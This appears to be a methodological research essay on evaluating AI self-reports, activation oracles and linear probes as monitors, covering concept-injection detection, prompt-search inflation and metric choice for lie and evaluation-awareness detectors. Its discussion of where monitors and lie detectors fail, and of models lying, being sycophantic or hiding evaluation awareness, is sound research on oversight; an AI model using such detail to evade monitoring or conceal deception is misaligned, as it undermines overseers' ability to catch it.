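For *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64 while the model processed an opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked about the injection. They wrote the model's side of that exchange themselves, so the model could not infer an injection from its own odd output. They started its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token.

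The baseline prompt described the injection correctly and gave no background. With this prompt, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model can access its earlier internal states when it processes later tokens, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the added text, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, so detections increased far more than false positives.

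A general tendency to say yes cannot explain this. If we treat the probabilities as yes-rates, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2. At the original d′, an FPR of 0.8% would have come with a TPR of only about 1.1%. The document also did more than move the model away from a probability near zero, where even a large change in logits barely changes the probability. The effect of an injection, measured in logits, grew from about 0.4 to 4.4. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages over nine concepts.

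Four other texts of similar length helped much less. They were meaningless Latin filler, a cheerful text about gardening, a poetic text about attention, and a history of introspection in human psychology. With the correct description of the injection, none of them raised balanced accuracy above 57%, compared with 70% for the document about models. The poetic text mainly affected the tendency to say yes. It raised the probability of "yes" to 47% without any injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability.

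The description of the experiment mattered too. In a vaguer version, the researchers told the model they could make a concept more salient and asked whether any concept seemed particularly salient "right now". Balanced accuracy was 68% without a background text and 72% to 84% with one, highest with the Latin filler. But this is a different question. A model could answer yes because the concept is still active, without detecting that anyone had intervened.

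### Where the signal fades

The researchers also used the logit lens to read a probability of "yes" from the activations at each layer. Injected and control trials began to differ around layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under injection, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. This pattern was similar across prompts, so a model that answers "no" may still have had a strong signal a few layers earlier. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to deny unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

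To check whether the activations also encoded which concept they had injected, they gave the model a numbered list and asked which one it was. They calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice, read at layer 62. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With the correct description, adding the document raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

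Across all 24 prompts, this measure correlated with detection sensitivity at 0.68 (p = .007). Being more willing to say yes would not help a model pick the right number from a list, so the correlation supports the view that some prompts improved discrimination. The evidence is not conclusive, because detection was at chance under the prompt with the highest mutual information (1.66 bits), and the injected vector might have persisted in the activations without the model recognising it as an injection.

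Two larger models showed no significant correlation (r = 0.23 and 0.19), and the same document had opposite effects on them. The table gives balanced accuracy with the correct description.

| Model | No background text | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama's false-positive rate rose to 97%. Its balanced accuracy implies a true-positive rate of about 73%, so Llama was less likely to say yes after an injection than without one. An experimenter who chose the prompt by testing it on either Qwen model would have concluded that Llama could not detect injections.

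*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports more stable results for Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Three of its seven prompts, including one that claimed injections were rare and asked the model to be conservative, gave moderate detection rates and no false positives. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Two other prompts gave more false positives and fewer detections in both models. One asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, and the other described injected thoughts as strong associations. Changing the threshold would move both rates in the same direction, so these prompts must have made the models worse at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one.

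Wording can also combine with an injection to produce false claims. When *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* tested absurd questions, Qwen3-235B claimed on 29% of trials at one setting that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so a bias toward saying yes explains only part of its detection rate.

### Three questions for one oracle

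An activation oracle's answers depend on the wording of the question even when the activations it is given stay the same. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Only driving gets the car there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo took activations from 16 of these replies, including those from the tokens that contained the recommendation, and asked an oracle three different questions about them.

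| Question to the oracle | Correct answers ("walk") |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The last question names the two options, so random guessing would get eight right on average, and 11 or more about 10% of the time. Better evidence comes from a control in which Jo gave the oracle activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable cases, so it did not say "walk" by default. But when the model had recommended driving, the oracle was right in only three of six cases. Its balanced accuracy in distinguishing the two recommendations was therefore about 0.59, on a very small sample.

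These results come from one small model and one task, and Jo calls them preliminary. But they show why a negative result from an oracle needs a positive control with the same wording. A researcher who had asked only the first question might have concluded that the activations contained no readable recommendation.

### Option order and forcing prefixes

In their study of unverbalized evaluation awareness, Donnelly and colleagues asked the oracle their question about evaluation and deployment with and without a forcing prefix, which is an instruction to answer with one of those two words. For each version, they scored both orders of the options and the average of the two. They did this with activations from three depths, which gave 18 readouts.

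Averaging scores over the two option orders removes a fixed preference for the first or last option, which can affect accuracy at a fixed threshold. *SCOPE* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, warns that accuracy is inflated when the right answer is in a model's preferred position. But a fixed preference shifts every score equally, so it cannot change their ranking or the AUROC. Averaging improves the ranking only if the preference varies between items, or if the two scores contain independent noise.

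The best of the 18 oracle readouts in this study used the forcing prefix and only the order with "deployment" first. Its median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.632. Averaging over both orders did no better. The table compares the best version of each method, using activations from the last token before the model began to reason.

| Method | Versions compared | Best median AUROC | Reference value |
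|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.632 | 0.580, best of the same 18 without the oracle's training |
| Linear probe | 10 | 0.661 | 0.692, 95th percentile of 12 neutral directions |
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 0.717 | 0.531, a previously published readout |

The reference values show how much the choice of readout can affect the result. With the oracle's training switched off, the winning readout had an AUROC of 0.362, which makes the trained oracle seem far better. But the untrained model reached 0.580 with its own best readout. Reversing the sign of the 0.362 readout would give 0.638, though nobody could know to reverse it without labels. The best probe also scored below the upper range of scores for directions unrelated to evaluation.

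The researchers chose the oracle's depth on the test benchmarks, but they chose the probes' layers on held-out data from the original model and fixed the Jacobian lens's layers in advance. They also picked the best version of each of the three methods on the test benchmarks. The methods' ranking also depends on which benchmarks are included. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the same oracle readout would have a median of 0.562 and the same probe 0.527.

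### How far do rewordings move scores?

The problem is older than self-reports about activations. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) cites 2020 work by Jiang and colleagues and by Bouraoui and colleagues on how models' answers depend on the exact wording of a prompt. The size of the effect varies widely across recent measurements.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used three equivalent prompts to make models simulate participants in psychology experiments. DeepSeek V3.2's scores differed across prompts by 1.3 percentage points in one experiment and 13.3 in another, so a small effect on one task doesn't reliably predict a small effect on another. Wording can also change which model scores higher. *AlienBench* (2026) compared a baseline prompt with five rewordings, and the rank correlation between the models' scores under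 two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because each model gave only ten responses per rewording.

Other scores change little with the wording. *DiffScore* (2026) evaluates summaries by how well a model can reconstruct their text. Its correlation with human ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.010 to 0.022 over seven templates. The paper attributes this stability to using reconstruction probabilities instead of instructions. But using probabilities does not by itself make a score stable, since the large effects in *Latent Introspection* were also changes in probabilities. In that paper, the model still had to interpret a question about itself.

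No simple rule seems to identify a good wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 prompts for judge models on six features, such as how strictly they specified the output format. None of the features consistently raised agreement between judges.

### Prompt search as tuning

When a researcher tries several wordings and reports the best, part of its lead is luck. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.60 and the researcher tests each on 100 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 0.049. If the prompts' errors are independent, the expected score of the best of K prompts on n items is roughly:

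best score ≈ p + m · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true accuracy and m is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws, m is 1.87, so the best prompt appears to have an accuracy of 0.69.

| Prompts tried | Apparent best, 100 items | Apparent best, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

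Prompts often fail on the same difficult items, which reduces the inflation from choosing the best-scoring prompt. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 appears to score about 0.66. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested small Qwen models with 8 to 256 selection items and found that the inflation from choosing the best of several rewritten prompts was about as large as a noise model predicts.

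Researchers have the same freedom with probes, because they choose the layer, token position and training set. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.058, so the best of 20 independent useless probes would score about 0.61. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so searching 20 of them inflates the result less. With an oracle, the researcher chooses both the wording of the question and the depth. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6-27B had an accuracy of only 6% at half depth.

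The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of data and test it on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares prompt selection to tuning the settings of a machine-learning model and warns against using the same labels for both steps. In the example above, the winning prompt would score 0.60 on average on 100 new items.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, go further and evaluate the search procedure itself. For a search with budget B, they define the target as:

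θ(B) = expected score on a new item, using the prompt that the search returns

One method starts from a shortlist of prompts and a set of items that the prompt search did not use. It repeatedly splits the items in two, weights the prompts by their scores on one part, and measures performance on the other. In experiments on MMLU-Pro, using this method could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

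### A fair search for both methods

A fair comparison of a self-report with a probe could follow these rules:

1. Give both methods the same search budget, and count every combination. Four layers, five token positions and one training set make 20 probes, which would match 20 wordings.
2. Choose the wording and the probe on one set of labelled items, set their thresholds on suitable controls, and test them on new items. If the comparison is about new concepts or new models, those should be new in the test set too.
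3. Run the same search on something that should fail, such as neutral directions or an oracle with its training switched off. Equal counts do not guarantee equal freedom, because 20 neighbouring layers differ less than 20 wordings.
4. Report the median and range over all versions as well as the test score of the chosen one.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that paraphrasing only the correct answer option raised multiple-choice scores by 5 to 9 points, so a researcher who looks for a better way to phrase "injected" should make the same effort for "not injected". If the probe uses activations from after the question, each rewording may also change the probe's scores, so the probe needs testing under every wording.

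### The best prompt or the typical prompt?

One view is that the best prompt shows what a model can report, and that results from a default prompt can badly understate it. If one wording gives 39.9% detections and 0.8% false positives, information about the injection must be able to reach the model's answer, even if another wording fails. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports this view with a stronger intervention than rewording. Adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives.

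One objection to using the best prompt is that an auditor does not know which one it is. Finding it requires cases with known answers, and a prompt that works for injected concepts may fail for a naturally occurring state such as a hidden goal. In *Latent Introspection*, the 32B model's balanced accuracy with the correct description was 70% under the best of six background conditions and between 42% and 57% under the other five. An auditor who had picked one of the six at random would probably have got a result close to chance. A long search for a prompt also weakens the claim that the model is reporting something by itself, because the result then depends partly on the labels used to choose the prompt, as a probe's result depends on the labels used to train it.

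Which prompt's result to use depends on the decision. A developer who relies on a model not noticing that someone has steered its activations should use the result from the best prompt, since a single wording that gets the model to notice is enough to break that assumption. A developer who plans to monitor a model by asking it questions needs the result for a prompt chosen on other models or other kinds of hidden state, because in practice the prompt will also be used on cases it wasn't chosen for. If no such data exist, the median over reasonable wordings is a better forecast than the maximum. The same issue arises when choosing a probe's layer, so comparing the best layer with self-reports from one default prompt compares a maximum with a typical result.

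## When does the choice of metric change which method wins?

Two metrics can give different winners even when the prompt, the threshold and the test data are fixed. AUROC depends on how a method ranks every positive case against every negative one. The true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% depends only on the cases near the top of the ranking. Accuracy depends on how common positive cases are. Calibration depends on whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

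### A reporter and a probe on the same trials

Suppose a model answers yes on 20 of 100 injected trials and on none of 100 control trials. Suppose also that a probe has a d′ of 1 on the same trials, and that its scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for injected and control trials.

To find the reporter's AUROC, take a random injected trial and a random control trial. The injected trial scores higher if the model said yes to it and no to the control, which has a probability of TPR × (1 − FPR). The two trials tie if both answers are yes or both are no. Counting ties as half gives:

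AUROC = TPR · (1 − FPR) + ½ · [TPR · FPR + (1 − TPR) · (1 − FPR)]

The products of TPR and FPR cancel, which leaves:

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

For the reporter this is (1 + 0.20 − 0)/2, or 0.60. The probe's AUROC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, and its balanced accuracy at the best threshold is Φ(1/2), or 0.69.

At an FPR of 1%, the probe's threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the control mean and 1.33 above the injected mean, so only 9% of injected trials score that high.

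| Metric | Reporter | Probe | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.76 | Probe |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.69 | Probe |
| TPR at an FPR of at most 1% | 20% | 9% | Reporter |
| Best accuracy when 5% of cases are positive | 0.96 | 0.95 | Reporter |

Always saying no would also score the probe's 0.95 in the last row.

The winner changes because the two ROC curves cross. The reporter's curve starts at a TPR of 20% with no false alarms and runs in a straight line to the top right corner. The probe's curve starts at zero and overtakes the reporter's at an FPR of about 4%. AUROC weights every FPR from 0% to 100% equally, even though few people would run a monitor that flags half of all harmless cases. The probe wins on AUROC because it leads across the other 96% of the range. If one curve were above the other everywhere, the same method would win in all four rows.

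The reporter's lead over the probe at low false-positive rates (FPRs) is fragile. It had no false alarms in 100 controls, but its true FPR could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the probe would catch 19% of injections and the reporter 20%, so the lead would almost vanish. The reporter's AUROC would fall only from 0.60 to 0.585.

### Why one report can have two AUROCs

A researcher could also convert the reporter's two rates into d′ and then into an AUROC. With the usual replacement of zero by 1/(2N), where N is the number of controls, the FPR becomes 0.005:

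d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.005) = −0.84 + 2.58 = 1.73

implied AUROC = Φ(1.73/√2) = 0.89

The reporter now beats the probe by 0.89 to 0.76, although no answer has changed.

The 0.60 is the area under the curve that the yes/no answers can produce, which treats the 80 injected trials with a "no" as indistinguishable from the controls. The 0.89 is the area under a smooth curve drawn through the reporter's one measured point, assuming that the model has normally distributed evidence behind its answers and says yes only when that evidence is very strong. If so, a more lenient threshold would yield many more detections. At an FPR of 50%, the smooth curve has a TPR of 96%, while mixing the yes/no answers at random with "always yes" would reach only 60%.

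The 200 answers can't show which is closer to the truth. A graded score from the same model, such as the logit difference between yes and no, would settle it. Such scores can contain more information than the answers do. Ferrara reports a model with an AUROC of 0.500 for its answers and 0.647 for its confidence, though 0.647 is still far below 0.89.

The implied AUROC grows with N, as d′ does, because the replacement is equivalent to half a false alarm, which is a lower false-alarm rate when there are more controls.

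| Controls, none with a false alarm | FPR used | d′ | Implied AUROC | AUROC of the yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.45 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

More controls strengthen the evidence that the FPR is low, but the model's behaviour is the same in every row. With a true FPR of 3%, d′ would be 1.04 and the implied AUROC would be 0.77, almost the same as the probe's. Most of the reporter's apparent lead therefore comes from the value substituted for the measured FPR of zero.

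### How common are positive cases?

Prevalence, the share of positive cases, does not affect TPR, FPR or AUROC as long as the cases within each class stay the same, but it greatly affects accuracy. The table gives the reporter's accuracy and the probe's accuracy at its best threshold for each prevalence.

| Positive cases | Reporter | Probe | Always saying no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
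| 20% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The probe is more accurate when more than about 34% of cases are positive. Experiments often use equal numbers of injected and control trials, but lies or hidden goals may be rare in ordinary use, so the method that is more accurate in an experiment can be less accurate in deployment.

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive, also depends on prevalence. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 conversations, of which 500 are positive. At an FPR of 1%, the probe flags 46 positive conversations and 95 harmless ones, so its precision is 33%. The reporter flags 100 positive conversations. If its true FPR is zero, its precision is 100%, but if its FPR is 3%, it also flags 285 harmless conversations and its precision is only 26%. This uncertainty about the FPR barely affected the reporter's AUROC.

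A developer who can put a price on errors can compare the methods directly. With prevalence π, a cost M for a missed case and a cost F for a false alarm, the expected cost per case is:

cost = π · (1 − TPR) · M + (1 − π) · FPR · F

At a prevalence of 5%, the reporter does better if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the probe does better if it is worse than that. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, which at this prevalence treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so it favors the probe.

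AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on which negatives a test includes. If the negatives come from several sources, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each source, weighted by the source's share of the negatives. For example, one lie detector might have an AUROC of 0.95 against ordinary chat and 0.60 against honest role-play, while another has 0.85 and 0.75. If 80% of the negatives are ordinary chat and the rest are role-play, the first detector has the higher pooled AUROC, 0.88 to 0.83. If the shares are reversed, the second has the higher pooled AUROC, 0.77 to 0.67.

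Correcting for deployment data from mixed sources raised the AUROCs of six models by 0.03 to 0.07 in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models recognise evaluations. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) studies the problem more generally, using published confidence scores for one language model on four question-answering datasets.

### Reversals in published probe results

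The worked example compares a yes/no report with a graded score, but curves can also cross when both methods return graded scores. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the probes found a direction by either subtracting average activations or logistic regression, then either scored the last token or averaged the scores over all tokens. The fifth used logistic regression and learned how much weight to give each token.

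On lies unlike those in the training data, the difference-of-averages probe that averaged over tokens had a higher AUROC than logistic regression on the last token (0.679 vs. 0.571), but it caught fewer lies at an FPR of 1% (1.8% vs. 2.3%).

This reversal is too small to show which of the two probes is better. The test had 398 lies and 398 honest answers, so the probes caught about seven and nine lies, and a probe that scored answers at random would have caught about four. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.7% to 3.6% and 1.0% to 4.3%, and they leave out the uncertainty in the threshold, which depends on the few highest-scoring honest answers. The rates do support the claim that both probes miss nearly all lies at this threshold. Logistic regression averaged over tokens was the best probe in this test on both metrics, with an AUROC of 0.722 and a TPR of 7.5%.

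Bajwa and Poesio's test of high-stakes conversations provides better evidence. The conversations came from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of exchanges between people and an assistant. GPT-4o had labelled each one as high or low stakes.

| Probe | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.755 | 7.3% |
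| Difference of averages, average over tokens | 0.737 | 2.3% |
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.687 | 2.5% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% |

The set has 2,984 conversations. If half are high-stakes, the probe in the third row caught about 34 of them and the probe in the last row caught about 82, even though the third-row probe's AUROC is 0.05 higher. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 48 cases. The order of the two best probes also depends on the metric, but the gap between them is smaller, at about 33 cases, and their confidence intervals for AUROC overlap.

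The shape of the score distributions explains the larger reversal. If the scores for each class were normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.737 would have a TPR of about 8% at an FPR of 1%, but this probe's TPR was only 2.3%. Some low-stakes conversations must therefore have received unusually high scores from it, which raised the threshold needed to keep the FPR at 1%. For the probe in the last row, the same calculation gives a TPR of 5%, close to the actual 5.5%.

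The same method can also win on two metrics by different margins. On a test of sycophancy in arithmetic, the difference-of-averages probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.879, and logistic regression with learned weights had 0.861. At an FPR of 1%, the difference-of-averages probe caught 20% of sycophantic replies and logistic regression caught 5%.

In Al Zami and colleagues' tests of lie detectors on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the better method depended on the metric. Averaged over five datasets, their knowledge direction had a higher AUROC than the supervised probe (0.825 against 0.778), but the probe detected more lies when each flagged 1% of honest answers (32% against 21%).

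Averaging over datasets is probably part of the reason. On the insider-trading dataset, the supervised probe ranked honest answers above lies. An AUROC far below 0.5 on one dataset lowers the mean substantially. At an FPR of 1%, however, guessing gives a TPR of 1%, so a probe's TPR can be at most one percentage point worse than guessing. A probe that fails badly on one kind of lie therefore loses more on mean AUROC than on mean TPR.

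Research on whether a model's training data included a given text offers a more extreme case. In *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a method with a near-chance AUROC sometimes had a higher TPR at an FPR of 5% than the method with the best AUROC on every model. The paper suggests that the weaker method picks out highly predictable documents, and treats its AUROC as a sign that it is unreliable overall. An auditor who needs only a few certain cases could still find a method useful if it reliably catches one kind of document. But the weaker method led only occasionally, and with several models and methods, some such leads will occur by chance.

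### Good ranking and good calibration

A confidence score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. The usual measure of the second property is the expected calibration error (ECE). Torrielli and colleagues sorted each oracle's answers to the secret-word task into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

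A lower ECE is better. These are three of their results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Confidence method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.217 | 0.037 | 0.666 |
| Forced choice among 20 words | 0.590 | 0.090 | 0.922 |
| Number the oracle writes | 0.217 | 0.783 | 0.500 |

Answer-token probability has the best calibration, while forced choice is far better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

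ECE can change greatly while AUROC stays the same. The oracle wrote "100" as its confidence almost every time but was right 21.7% of the time, so its ECE was 1 − 0.217, or 0.783. If it had always written "21.7", its ECE would have been zero and its AUROC would still have been 0.500. Torrielli and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a weak ranking. Fitting a rescaling on half of the data, using labels for which answers were correct, gave nearly every method a low ECE on every oracle. A rescaling cannot change the order of the scores, so it cannot improve a weak ranking. A researcher with labelled answers should therefore choose the method with the better AUROC and rescale it. Without labels, answer-token probability's ECE of 0.037 is hard to rely on, because the same method had an ECE of 0.255 on Qwen3-8B. Forced choice was more consistent,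 with an ECE between 0.078 and 0.131 on all four oracles.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On Qwen3-8B, agreement over 20 samples had a slightly lower ECE than forced choice (0.057 against 0.078), but forced choice had the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.163). The two methods were scored on different sets of answers, as forced choice was right more often.

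A high AUROC does not mean that a method's probabilities are well calibrated. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026), two detectors of AI-written text had AUROCs of at least 0.93 on a dataset left out of their training, but their outputs were not well calibrated.

### A competition that changed its ranking metric

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, offers a test of whether changing the metric matters among real entries. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reports that the public leaderboard used balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC.

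EleutherAI gives no reason for the switch. Before the competition began, the organisers had announced in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) that average AUROC on hidden test sets would decide the final ranking. The switch matched the leaderboard to that metric, which may have been its purpose.

Switching the metric from balanced accuracy to AUROC did not change which team led. EleutherAI was ahead of a team called SAIN by 0.890 to 0.833 on balanced accuracy, and then by 0.945 to about 0.90 on AUROC. SAIN overtook it on the last day with an AUROC of about 0.97, after a series of improvements to its detector. EleutherAI reports only AUROC for SAIN's final entries, so it is unclear whether SAIN would also have won on balanced accuracy.

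Two of the organisers' baseline probes did swap places in the ranking. The mean probe averages its score over the tokens of the response, while the follow-up probe scores the model's activations after a question about whether it lied. EleutherAI tested both on three model families and two datasets, Iris and Notus.

| Baseline | AUROC, mean of six tests | Balanced accuracy, mean of six tests | AUROC, Qwen on Iris | Balanced accuracy, Qwen on Iris |
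|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.644 | 0.538 | 0.950 | 0.635 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.632 | 0.555 | 0.989 | 0.818 |

Most of the balanced accuracies were close to 0.50, so the Qwen test on Iris largely determined that average. The mean probe ranked those transcripts well, with an AUROC of 0.950. If its scores for positive and negative transcripts were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.88. Its actual balanced accuracy was 0.635, which suggests that the threshold was badly placed. Entrants had to submit a score and a yes/no decision for each transcript, so their choice of threshold affected balanced accuracy but not AUROC.

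The swap itself is weak evidence. With 400 transcripts per test, half of them lies, each average AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.012 from chance alone, as large as the difference between the probes.

The metric had a clearer effect on how hard the benchmark looked. A baseline that used a small language model to judge the transcripts averaged 0.961 on Iris by AUROC and 0.821 by balanced accuracy. EleutherAI argues that the AUROC score makes Iris look almost solved from the start, but concedes that the balanced accuracy is much weaker.

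Other choices could move a detector much further up or down the ranking. Al Zami and colleagues later scored their own detectors on eight of the ten hidden datasets. Their persona direction would have ranked 11th of 30 with the models' reasoning left out, as in the competition's starter code, and third with it included.

### Is AUROC a good default?

The main argument for AUROC is that researchers can use it without agreeing on a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio chose it over accuracy because logistic regression centres its scores on zero and a difference of averages does not, so no single threshold is fair to both. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026), on a competition to detect training data, used AUROC because the field has no agreed FPR. AUROC also makes good use of small datasets. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, it compares 10,000 positive-negative pairs, whereas the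 threshold for an FPR of 1% depends on one or two scores. Bajwa and Poesio left out the TPR at 1% FPR for any dataset with fewer than 100 negatives.

However, AUROC mostly weights false-positive rates that a monitor would never use. It also doesn't show when a threshold fails on new data, as happened with Al Zami and colleagues' probe on denials of hazardous knowledge. Supporters of AUROC can reply that a threshold is easier to fix than a ranking, which is true when someone has suitable negative examples for resetting the threshold.

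The objection is stronger when one of the methods is a yes/no report, because the report's many tied scores lower its AUROC regardless of which errors it makes. Giving the report a graded score removes much of this disadvantage. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a language model's answers as a detector of alignment failures, uses AUROC as its main metric and recommends keeping the answer probabilities instead of only the top answer. If the report has no graded score, it is fairer to match the probe's FPR to the report's.

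AUROC is therefore a sensible default for asking whether a score contains information about a property, and a poor one for choosing a monitor.

| Purpose | Metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether activations or answers contain information about a property | AUROC on graded scores | Confidence interval; sources of the negatives |
| Comparing a probe with a yes/no report | TPR of the probe at the report's FPR | Number of controls; upper limit on the report's FPR |
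| Running a monitor when reviewers can check few cases | TPR at the highest FPR the reviewers can handle | Number of negatives; data used to set the threshold |
| Deciding how far to trust a single flag | Precision | Expected prevalence in use |
| Choosing between monitors when the costs of errors are known | Expected cost per case | Prevalence; cost of a miss relative to a false alarm |
| Deciding which oracle answers to check first | AUROC for correctness, or accuracy among the most confident answers | Accuracy over all answers |
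| Using a confidence score as a probability | ECE and Brier score | AUROC; any labels used for rescaling |
| Testing whether a report and a probe track the same state | Rank correlation within each group | Distribution of both scores |
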